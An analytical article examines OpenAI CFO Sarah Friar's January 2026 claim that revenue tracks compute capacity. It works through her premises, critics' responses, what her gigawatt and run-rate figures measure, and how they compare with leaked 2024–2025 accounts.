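# OpenAI's January 2026 argument that compute capacity drives its revenue growth

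## What Sarah Friar published in January 2026

OpenAI is an American company that develops large AI models and makes ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in late 2022. Consumers and companies pay for ChatGPT subscriptions, and software developers pay by usage to build the models into their own products. Sarah Friar has been OpenAI's chief financial officer since June 2024, according to *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026). On 18 January 2026, she published *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a short essay on the company's website.

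Most of the essay is about what people do with ChatGPT and how OpenAI charges them for it. Most of the attention went to one paragraph in the middle, where Friar compares OpenAI's computing capacity with its revenue over three years, finds that both grew about tenfold, and concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute". She adds that the company would have grown even faster with more compute. OpenAI had good reason to want this to be true, since it planned to spend far more on computing capacity than it earned.

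### What compute is, and why OpenAI orders it years ahead

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power a company can use to train and run models. For OpenAI, this is mostly specialized chips that it rents in other companies' data centers. Training creates a model. The chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, often for months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output is good. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

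Friar does not split her compute figures between inference and training, which affect revenue differently. Customers pay for inference, either monthly or by usage, and each additional answer requires more of it. Training and the experiments that precede it earn nothing directly, but they can increase revenue later if the new model attracts or keeps customers.

Nobody can buy this capacity at short notice, because a data center needs land, power, cooling, chips and many skilled workers. Three days after the essay appeared, Friar joined a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos with executives whose companies build data centers. Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026) has the transcript. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said that a site four years earlier had 100 electricians, 80 of them experts, while a site now has 2,000 electricians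 and still only 80 experts. Peng Xiao, who heads the Emirati company G42, said that more than 7,000 construction workers in the Abu Dhabi desert were adding about 250 megawatts a quarter. Each quarter's addition is slightly more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2023.

Friar explained what this means for a buyer on the OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), released the day after her essay. She has to decide now about compute for 2028, 2029 and 2030, because nobody will start building the data centers without orders today. OpenAI mostly rents, which keeps the buildings and much of the borrowing on its partners' books, but a rental contract for a future year still commits it to pay. She is therefore betting on demand several years out, and the January figures are her evidence that the demand will be there.

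### The figures and the flywheel

| End of year | Compute | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion |
| Growth over the two years | 9.5 times | 10 times |

The compute column measures computing capacity by the electric power the equipment can draw, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is well above the revenue recorded for the year. On the podcast, Friar rounded the 2025 figures to 2 GW and $20 billion. With that rounding, the ratio is $10 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt in place at year-end in every year.

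Friar explains the match between compute and revenue as a cycle she calls a flywheel, after the heavy wheel that is hard to start but then keeps turning on its own momentum. Spending on compute pays for research, which produces stronger models. Stronger models make better products, which more people adopt. Adoption brings in revenue, which OpenAI spends on more compute, and the cycle, which Friar says "compounds," starts again from a higher level.

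In the cycle Friar describes, revenue leads to more compute as well as compute to more revenue. If it works as she describes, the two would rise together whichever was driving the other. Friar also writes that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals", meaning that it releases money for capacity in stages, as demand appears. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) took this policy as the reason compute and revenue growth match. That seems a fair reading, and it somewhat weakens the case that compute drives revenue. If a company adds capacity whenever demand appears, its compute and revenue will rise together, so the match is poor evidence about what would have happened with capacity to spare.

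Friar also concedes that the relationship is less close from month to month than in the yearly figures, with capacity sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it.

### The argument in four premises

Friar does not set her argument out step by step. Put together from the essay and from her remarks in the same week, it runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: OpenAI's revenue has tracked its compute.

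Premise 2: The supply of compute, and not demand, limited that revenue.

Premise 3: More compute would therefore have brought faster growth.

Premise 4: The relation will continue, so OpenAI is right to secure capacity early.

She states the first premise outright, and it is the only one of the four for which she gives numbers.

The argument's second premise is that OpenAI itself was compute-constrained, with more demand at its current prices than its compute could serve. The essay only partly states this. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and writes that access to it decides who can grow, but that is a weaker claim about the whole market. She did make the stronger claim aloud within days, calling compute "the binding constraint today" in Davos and saying on the podcast that OpenAI had products it could not launch and models it could not train for lack of it. Vinod Khosla, an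 early investor in OpenAI and the other guest on the podcast, went further and said that only the availability of compute was limiting demand, though both he and Friar have a large stake in people believing this.

Premise 2 is also in some tension with the essay's focus for 2026. Friar names this as "practical adoption", by which she means closing the gap between what the models can do and what people do with them. That is an odd priority for a business that could sell everything it had the capacity to produce. Khosla guessed on the podcast that only a single-digit percentage of users use even 30% of what AI can do. This doesn't contradict premise 2, since a company can be short of chips for its heaviest users while most of the others barely use the product.

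In the essay, Friar states premise 3 as a belief, writing that "we firmly believe" more compute would have sped up adoption and sales, and offers no further support. In Davos she said more bluntly that with more compute, OpenAI would have had more products and more revenue, and would have released its most advanced models six, twelve or even eighteen months sooner. Past growth alone cannot establish premise 3, because the premise is about what would have happened with more compute. The premise does follow from premise 2 if OpenAI would have put the extra compute into things customers were ready to pay for in those years.

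The last premise is mostly implied. The essay describes the compounding cycle and says that securing compute takes commitments "made years in advance", but it contains no revenue forecast, so the reader has to connect the two. Friar came closest to connecting them herself on the podcast, where she went straight from "more compute, more revenue" to the orders she must place for 2028 and after. The first three premises concern growth from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while the fourth extends the pattern to a company many times that size, and most of the money depends on it. Friar does hedge, writing that OpenAI builds flexibility into its contracts and avoids committing to more than the market has justified. If the contracts are that flexible, OpenAI could survive being wrong about premise 4.

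### The months before the essay

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made the central claim about four months earlier. In his September 2025 post *Abundant Intelligence*, he wrote that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue", in a sentence about how OpenAI would finance its plans to build. He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He distinguished the compute that runs models from the compute that improves them, but gave no figures linking either to sales. Friar's essay can be read as supplying those figures. The Decoder, in *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth*, connected Altman's post with a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI by the chipmaker Nvidia. It also reported the complaint that such deals are circular, because Nvidia's money goes to OpenAI on condition that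 OpenAI spends it on Nvidia's chips.

By then OpenAI needed figures to justify its compute commitments, which had reached roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. In a letter to Altman ten days after the essay, US Senator Warren (2026) compared that sum with OpenAI's $20 billion of annualized revenue. Friar had added to the worry on 5 November 2025, when she suggested in an interview that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, but Warren still asked for assurances that the company would not seek a bailout. Friar said in Davos that the charge of circular deals implies the demand isn't real, and she completely rejected that implication.

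OpenAI was also seeking new income from advertising. Two days before Friar's essay, it announced that it would test ads on some American users of ChatGPT's free version and $8-a-month plan, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026). About 95% of ChatGPT's users were on the free version at the time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) reports Friar's defense that OpenAI means to serve people who cannot pay and needs a strong business to do so. She does not discuss how advertising bears on her argument about compute. Ads earn money from answers that OpenAI already gives away, so they could raise revenue without any new chips.

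Then there was the prospect of a stock market listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI May Target $1 Trillion Valuation in IPO, Reuters Says* (2025) relayed the first detailed report in October, together with a spokesperson's reply that a listing was "not our focus". In the week after her essay, Friar told a Fox interviewer that it was "a question of when", as Estrada recounts. By the end of January, according to Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, OpenAI was reportedly aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026 and had begun informal talks with banks. (It filed confidentially in June, but Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, according to the investor research site Sacra.)

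### How the press and the critics received it

The first reports mostly repeated the figures. Reuters' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* (2026) led with the revenue and included, without comment, the claim that its growth had closely tracked computing capacity. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* presented the essay as an answer to critics who doubted that OpenAI could earn enough to justify its infrastructure deals.

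Others were more suspicious of the timing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* suggested that a cynical reader could see the essay as damage control before a stock market listing. The Decoder, in *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, noted that OpenAI needed to convince investors during a huge funding round, and left open whether the formula would hold. Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, thought the shift to practical adoption was perhaps the bigger news. A company raising money has a motive to publish flattering figures, but that motive is not evidence that the figures are wrong.

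The technology analyst Benedict Evans was one of two later critics of Friar's reasoning. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, published in February 2026, he reproduced her diagram with the caption "a 1:1 relationship between capex and revenue is not a flywheel". Friar compares revenue with gigawatts rather than capital expenditure (capex), but the objection still holds, because a flywheel should get easier to turn. If each new gigawatt brings in the same $10 billion as the last, OpenAI gains no advantage from its earlier growth and needs as much new capacity as ever for each further step. Evans suspects that all this spending may earn the company a place among the big AI developers and little else.

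The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on how much compute AI progress consumes, discussed Friar's charts on 3 February in Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. The two curves matched so closely that he was a bit skeptical. He concluded that the numbers are probably real but that the implied model, in which compute drives revenue, is wrong. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. He also suggested that OpenAI might set its prices so that revenue keeps pace with investment. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue, unless OpenAI was in effect choosing how much revenue to take and accepting slower growth in its market as a result. If revenue determines compute, as he thought more likely, premise 3 loses much of its support.

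Another participant in the thread, Nick Laing, predicted that nobody would see the graph again, because the trend would not last and OpenAI would pick other charts the following year. Friar has since returned to the theme at least twice. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), dated 31 July, she describes much the same cycle but focuses on getting more work out of each unit of compute, and writes that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure". In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), dated 8 September, she again describes revenue as funding research and infrastructure, and says OpenAI judges each investment by the demand it can serve and the returns it brings. Neither essay gives a figure in gigawatts or compares compute with revenue.

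## What the gigawatt figures measure

Friar states compute capacity in gigawatts, a unit of electric power, but does not define how she uses the unit. Data center companies use power as shorthand for computing capacity because the electricity a site can draw determines how much compute it can deliver (Fortune, 2025). A one-gigawatt site needs enough substations, cooling and transmission capacity to supply nearly a million homes.

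Power is often the best figure available to outsiders. AI developers rarely disclose which chips they have, according to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published capacity figures covering several years, and it gave them in watts.

Two data centers with the same power supply can do very different amounts of computing. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, and any chip can sit idle. Better software also gets more out of the same hardware. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20% and make text generation over 15% more efficient. Gains like these can increase what OpenAI sells without raising its gigawatt figure.

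### IT power and facility power

Data center capacity can mean either IT power, the draw of the chips, servers and networking, or facility power, the draw of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

Epoch AI calculated that a data center running Nvidia's GB200 chips at full load draws 2.44 watts for each watt its AI chips draw. The servers draw 1.53 watts per chip watt because they also contain ordinary processors, memory and internal connections. Switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14%, which gives the IT power. Cooling, lighting and losses add another 40% to that (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44). The chips therefore account for only about 41% of the site's power.

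The last factor, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is facility power divided by IT power, and it varies from site to site. Epoch AI assumes a peak-load PUE of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, uses an average of 1.3 for AI systems and puts the global average for all data centers at around 1.6.

If Friar's 1.9 GW is IT power, the sites would need about 2.7 GW in total at a PUE of 1.4. If it is facility power, about 1.4 GW would reach the computing equipment at the same PUE.

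Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the 1.9 GW refers to IT power rather than facility power. It argues in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and an earlier newsletter that technology companies usually quote IT power, and that this reading agrees better with an estimate based on OpenAI's spending. Reading the figure as facility power can give a total of just over 1 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip), which Epoch considers surprisingly low.

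Fortune describes gigawatts as a measure of the whole facility. According to Epoch AI's newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), compute estimates are up to about 30% smaller if the figures are read this way, roughly the effect of dividing by 1.4. A later model allows a power usage effectiveness (PUE, the ratio of a facility's total power to the power its computing equipment uses) as high as 1.7, which would cut the estimate by about 40%.

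The definition doesn't change the growth rate if OpenAI used the same one in all three years. It matters more when comparing the 1.9 GW with announced projects. Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and its partners, has a target of 10 GW. If that target covers whole facilities and Friar's figure covers only IT power, comparing the two directly overstates the planned expansion.

### Year-end capacity and the year's average

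Friar's essay labels each compute figure only with a year. OpenAI's chart of the same figures, shown in Epoch's newsletter, labels them "ending GW" and marks 2025 as an estimate, which suggests that they measure capacity at the end of each year. Friar's figure of 0.2 GW for 2023 also fits that reading, since Gardizy (2025), in *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*, a newsletter from the technology news site The Information, put OpenAI's capacity at 230 megawatts at the start of 2024.

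The same newsletter reported that OpenAI expected to finish 2025 with about 2.4 GW, half a gigawatt more than the 1.9 GW Friar gave less than four months later. Some capacity may have arrived late, or the source may have been counting facility power, since 1.9 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.26 would come to 2.4 GW. OpenAI repeated the 1.9 GW figure for 2025 in an April 2026 memo to investors, reported by Quartz (2026).

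The figures are also heavily rounded, which matters most for the smallest one. Epoch measured the bars in OpenAI's chart and found that they matched the rounded labels, so the chart is no more precise. Anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW rounds to 0.2, so compute could have grown anywhere from about 7 to 13 times over two years. If the 230 megawatts in The Information's report is on the same basis as Friar's figures, compute grew 8.3 times rather than 9.5. Compute grew at least about sevenfold in any case, but its close match with tenfold revenue growth is partly a result of rounding.

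A year-end figure also overstates the capacity a fast-growing company had during the year. OpenAI began 2025 with 0.6 GW and ended it with 1.9 GW, so its average was 1.25 GW if capacity rose steadily, and lower if most of the new capacity arrived late in the year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which is $8.6 billion per gigawatt of year-end capacity but $13 billion per gigawatt of average capacity, assuming steady growth. The average is the right divisor here because the spending covers the whole year. The year-end figure is suited to rates measured in December.

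Even the average measures capacity rather than use. The Uptime Institute warns against confusing the power AI systems consume with the capacity of their data centers, and Epoch counts compute as used if it was available to the developer, even if some of it was idle at times. Friar's figures therefore don't measure how busy the chips were, which one would want to know before concluding that OpenAI was short of them.

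OpenAI rents nearly all of this capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so adding its gigawatts to theirs counts the same capacity twice. It rented from a single provider three years before Friar's essay and from several by the time she wrote it.

### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch converts OpenAI's power supply into H100-equivalents to estimate how much computing it supports. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centers. Its specified peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI training. A chip with twice that peak counts as two H100-equivalents.

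Epoch starts with the capacity OpenAI added each year, 0.4 GW in 2024 and 1.3 GW in 2025. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on contracts that typically last around five years, so older chips stay in use and most of the capacity added each year comes from new chips.

Epoch next estimates which chips these were. OpenAI has not published a list, but it relied mainly on Nvidia in these years, and Epoch assumes that OpenAI's other chip deals, including one with AMD, had not reached significant scale by the end of 2025. Epoch also assumes that OpenAI's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time, excluding models made for the Chinese market. The mix has to be measured by power rather than by number of chips. In Epoch's example, Nvidia sells a million chips that need 1,500 watts each and a million that need 1,000 watts each. The first kind accounts for 60% of the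 power, so if OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, Epoch would assign 60 megawatts to the first kind and 40 to the second.

Chips appear in sales data before they are running in data centers, because they must first be shipped, assembled into servers and installed. Epoch allows for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle estimate of about one quarter. CoreWeave once reported that installation took about three months, and later that it took only weeks. Nvidia was moving from Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) to Blackwell (the GB200 and GB300), so a longer lag would mean that more of OpenAI's 2025 additions were Hoppers, which do less computing per watt. A longer lag was a real possibility, since overheating racks reportedly delayed many early GB200 installations by months. Uncertainty about the lag alone can shift the estimate of computing power per megawatt from about 17% below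 the central figure to 16% above it.

Epoch then divides the power assigned to each type of chip by the watts one chip needs, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. This gives the number of chips of that type, which Epoch multiplies by each chip's rating in H100-equivalents.

A megawatt of IT power provides 76% more computing power with GB200s than with the older H100s. An H100's share of its server's power is 1,275 watts, or 1,453 watts after adding 14% for equipment outside the server, so a megawatt can run about 688 H100s. A GB200 needs 1,833 watts in the server and about 2,090 with the same addition, so a megawatt can run only 478 of them. But each GB200 has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, for a total of about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

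Applied to OpenAI's capacity, the method gives the middle estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |
| Growth over the two years | 9.5 times | 17 times | 1.8 times |

The last column is the third divided by the second. It starts below the H100's 688 because the model also includes the A100, an older, less efficient chip. In Epoch's central estimate, OpenAI had roughly three Hoppers for every two Blackwells by the end of 2025, leaving the A100s aside, but the Blackwells supplied more than 60% of the computing power.

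OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5 times, while its computing power grew about 17 times. If Friar had measured compute by computing power instead of power capacity, its growth would not have matched the tenfold revenue growth she cited.

Epoch estimated the uncertainty by running its model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, such as the rounding, the lag and the meaning of OpenAI's gigawatts. In 90% of the runs, the result was between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and between about 276,000 and 485,000 for the end of 2024. The bottom of the 2025 range is more than twice the top of the 2024 range, so capacity clearly grew, though the exact amount is uncertain.

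The assumption about the mix of chips is the most doubtful, because OpenAI may have bought a different mix from Nvidia's average customer. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. OpenAI's total would be above Epoch's middle estimate if it adopted Blackwell early, and below it if it relied heavily on older chips for everyday answers.

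H100-equivalents compare chips by their theoretical peak arithmetic speed, and actual performance may differ. The 8-bit rating also suits training better than running models for users. According to Epoch AI, running models more likely relies on a more compact format, such as 4-bit numbers. The 17-fold increase is therefore only a rough guide to how much more work OpenAI's hardware could do for customers.

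### The check against cloud spending

Epoch tests the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It uses these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the going hourly price of renting a chip.

If spending grew smoothly between the two years, it would have reached about $25 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch's spending method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at that point. That works out to about $1.75 an hour for each, a plausible rental price at the time.

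| End of year | Estimate from power | Estimate from spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24 to 2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

(The power estimates differ slightly from those above because they come from another run of the same model.)

For 2025, the two methods differ by only 6%. This is reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent. Epoch reads the gigawatts as IT power partly because that reading fits spending better, so the two should roughly agree.

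For 2024, the estimate of OpenAI's compute based on spending is about 30% higher than the one based on power. The ranges overlap heavily, so the estimates are consistent, but the difference affects the growth rate. Compute grew about 4.5 times during 2025 on the power estimates and 3.2 times on the spending estimates. Epoch prefers the power estimates because OpenAI directly disclosed its capacity at each year-end, while estimating year-end compute from a year's spending requires further assumptions.

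The 2024 bill is also the less certain of the two. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI broke it down into $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and about $2 billion for research. Reports gave only $1 billion for research, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years and doubled it. Without the doubling, the bill would be $5.8 billion, narrowing the gap. The figures also include a forecast for the last quarter of 2024, because they came from documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September.

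OpenAI's accounts for 2025 suggest that the later bill is roughly the right size. TechSpot reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and had a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, much of it presumably for running models, for a total of about $18 billion. This total is a rough guide because it includes some costs other than compute and leaves out research compute rented from companies other than Microsoft.

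Nvidia's annual report provides a looser check. Nvidia wrote there that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13% of that.

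### The models that Microsoft runs

Customers can also use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which has a license to them and runs them in its own products, such as its Copilot assistant, and on its Azure cloud service for software developers. This takes a good deal of computing power, and OpenAI has not made clear whether its gigawatt figures include it.

Epoch thinks the figures probably exclude this capacity. OpenAI did not pay for it or control it, and could not have moved it to research. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that counting it would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50%. By September, Epoch treated 25% as the high estimate. At the end of 2025, an extra 25% would have been almost half a gigawatt, or about 435,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch's power estimate, that is more than OpenAI's entire capacity a year earlier.

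Leaving this capacity out makes sense when measuring what OpenAI can devote to its own research and products. But Friar compares compute with revenue, and Microsoft's use of the models brought OpenAI some revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of what Microsoft earned from these products. (Separately, Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's own revenue, as the technology writer Zitron describes in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*.) If her gigawatt figures exclude Microsoft's capacity but her revenue figures include OpenAI's share of Microsoft's sales, some of the revenue came from compute that isn't in the comparison.

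Adding Microsoft's capacity for OpenAI's models would raise all three figures, but it would leave the 9.5-fold growth unchanged if that capacity was always the same fraction of OpenAI's own. If the fraction was larger in 2023, when OpenAI had only 0.2 GW of its own, than in later years, the combined total grew more slowly than Friar's figures.

The mismatch should not affect comparisons for later years. Under a revised agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of this revenue, so compute figures that exclude Microsoft's capacity now cover the same activity as the revenue figures.

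## What the revenue figures measure, and how closely they follow compute

Friar's revenue figures of $2 billion, $6 billion and over $20 billion are all annualized run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. The Information used the same definition when it reported OpenAI's run rate in December 2023. By 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, OpenAI was multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13. The two methods give nearly the same result because 13 four-week periods total 364 days.

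Recognized revenue is the revenue a company books over a quarter or year as it delivers what customers have paid for. If somebody buys a year of ChatGPT in December, OpenAI can book only about a twelfth of the price that year. Auditors check recognized revenue, while a private company can largely choose how to calculate its run rate. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* calls the methods opaque, which makes the figures easy to dispute.

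Annual revenue and annualized run rate are nearly the same for a company that grows slowly, but they differ a lot for OpenAI, and people often confuse them. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025) describes an interview in which a podcast host asked Altman how a company with $13 billion of annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied that revenue was well above that. OpenAI booked about $13 billion for 2025, so the host's number was right as a yearly total. But if revenue grew steadily through the year, the run rate had reached about $17 billion by the time the interview came out at the end of October. Altman didn't say which measure he meant, so both men could have been right.

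### The accounts that leaked in June 2026

Friar's figures had no outside check for five months. Then Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gave numbers from audited accounts he had seen. The accounts show recognized revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025, with costs far above revenue in both years.

Zitron, a severe critic of the AI industry's finances, shared the numbers with the Financial Times. The newspaper's *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* reports that people familiar with the matter confirmed them and that OpenAI declined to comment. Garfinkle (2026) repeated both revenue figures in Fortune and found them plausible, given how many people use ChatGPT.

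*OpenAI's First Half Results*, an earlier report by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, also gives some support for the 2024 figure. It drew on disclosures to shareholders and reported revenue of about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, about 16% more than in all of 2024. That implies 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion.

At first sight the accounts seem to contradict Friar, since $13.07 billion is a third less than $20 billion. The gap is about what one should expect. Suppose revenue triples over a year and grows by the same percentage every month. In January the company earns at little more than a third of its December rate, and it gets near the December rate only at the end. The total for the year is then

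(closing rate − opening rate) ÷ ln(closing rate ÷ opening rate),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a closing rate of 1 and an opening rate of one third, this gives 0.667 ÷ 1.099, or about 0.61. A company whose revenue triples smoothly should therefore book about 61% of its closing run rate.

| Year | Friar's closing run rate | 61% of it | Revenue in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.7 billion |
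| 2025 | $20 billion | $12.1 billion | $13.07 billion |

The 2024 figures agree to within 2%. For 2025, revenue in the accounts is about 8% higher than the estimate. Friar wrote "$20B+", and The Information later put the year-end run rate at $21.4 billion. Using $21.4 billion doesn't reduce the difference, because growth from $6 billion to $21.4 billion is more than a tripling, which lowers the ratio to 0.57 and leaves the estimate at $12.1 billion.

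Most of the difference arose in the second half of the year. If OpenAI's annual run rate had risen smoothly from $6 billion to $21.4 billion, the company would have earned $4.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $7.9 billion in the second. It actually earned $4.3 billion and then almost $8.8 billion. Growth may have come early in the second half and slowed toward December. The accounts may also include income that OpenAI leaves out of its run rate. Zitron lists an $867 million payment to OpenAI in 2025 from SoftBank, one of its large investors. That is about the size of the gap, but he doesn't say what the payment was for. In any case, the accounts show somewhat more revenue than Friar's figures imply, so they give no reason to think she exaggerated.

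The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI was generating $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024, which conflicts with Friar's figures but is hard to take literally. It implies a run rate of about $4 billion, and dividing that by 0.6 GW gives less than $7 billion per gigawatt instead of her $10 billion. But if the fourth quarter brought in exactly $1 billion, the first three must have averaged $900 million to reach $3.7 billion for the year. OpenAI had been earning only about $400 million a quarter at the end of 2023, so its revenue would have had to double almost at once and then stall. If its annual run rate instead tripled smoothly to $6 billion over 2024, fourth-quarter revenue would have been $1.31 billion, which a newspaper rounding to whole billions would print as $1 billion.

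### The starting figure

Friar's $2 billion for 2023 is the least well supported of her three revenue figures. No leaked accounts cover that year, and in December 2023 The Information reported a lower figure, writing that annualized revenue had recently passed $1.6 billion, up from $1.3 billion in mid-October.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. The newspaper's measure used the previous month's revenue, which would have been November's. Revenue was growing by about 10% a month, so December's run rate would have been near $1.8 billion, which rounds to $2 billion. Friar's figure is therefore fair as a rounded number, but the rounding makes the growth she calculates from it imprecise. Growth from $1.8 billion to $20 billion is 11 times, and from $1.6 billion to $21.4 billion it is more than 13 times. The smallest compute figure, 0.2 GW, is also rounded, so growth calculated from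 it is imprecise too.

### Sales made through cloud partners

Run rates and recognized revenue both depend on how a company counts sales that others make on its behalf. OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, count these sales differently.

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use an AI model through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. A developer that books gross records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while one that books net records only the part it keeps. Anthropic books gross, counting all sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its own revenue and their shares as sales and marketing costs, according to The Decoder. Until April 2026, OpenAI booked net for sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a $100 sale added $20 to its revenue.

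OpenAI reports the full amount of its direct sales, including Microsoft's share. If a customer pays OpenAI $100, OpenAI reports $100 in revenue even though Microsoft is entitled to $20 of it. The two companies also split the money when Microsoft makes the sale, but OpenAI then reports only its own share.

American accounting rules allow both treatments, depending on whether the developer is the principal in the sale or only an agent. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says this depends on who controls the customer relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI regarded Microsoft as the principal for Azure sales. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions because of their contracts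 and how they argue the point to the regulator.

OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google inflate its run rate, according to Morningstar. Estimates of the effect vary, partly because they measure different things. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would cut its revenue by about 6% to 10%. That range is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for 2025, when Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million, or 8% of its $4.5 billion in revenue. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* that gross booking would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate.

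The $8 billion looks high next to the leaked accounts. If gross booking adds $8 billion, Azure sales run at $10 billion a year, of which OpenAI's 20% share is $2 billion. But Zitron found that Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in 2025. Azure sales may have grown very quickly after that, or the $303 million may not be the whole share.

Net booking is better for testing Friar's claim. Her gigawatts probably leave out the capacity that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, so her revenue should leave out Microsoft's sales of those models too. Net booking removes four fifths of those sales. The remaining fifth has no matching compute, but it is only about 2% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue if the $303 million is the whole share, and roughly 8% of its run rate in early 2026 if the $8 billion is right. Gross booking suits Anthropic because Anthropic pays for the compute behind its cloud partners'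 sales, and estimates of its compute include that capacity. Each company's revenue therefore roughly matches its own compute, although the two revenue figures aren't measured the same way.

### Revenue per gigawatt, per chip and per dollar

Premise 1 of Friar's argument is that OpenAI's revenue has tracked its compute. Whether it did depends on how one measures compute. Friar used electrical power, in gigawatts. Epoch AI combined her figures with Nvidia's chip sales to estimate computing power in H100-equivalents, a closer measure of the work the hardware can do. A third measure is OpenAI's reported spending on renting cloud compute, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because that spending covers whole years, the comparable revenue figure is recognized revenue.

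| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue per year-end gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Annualized revenue per year-end H100-equivalent | $19,400 | $15,500 | $11,500 |
| Recognized revenue per dollar of cloud spending | no figure | $0.54 | $0.80 |

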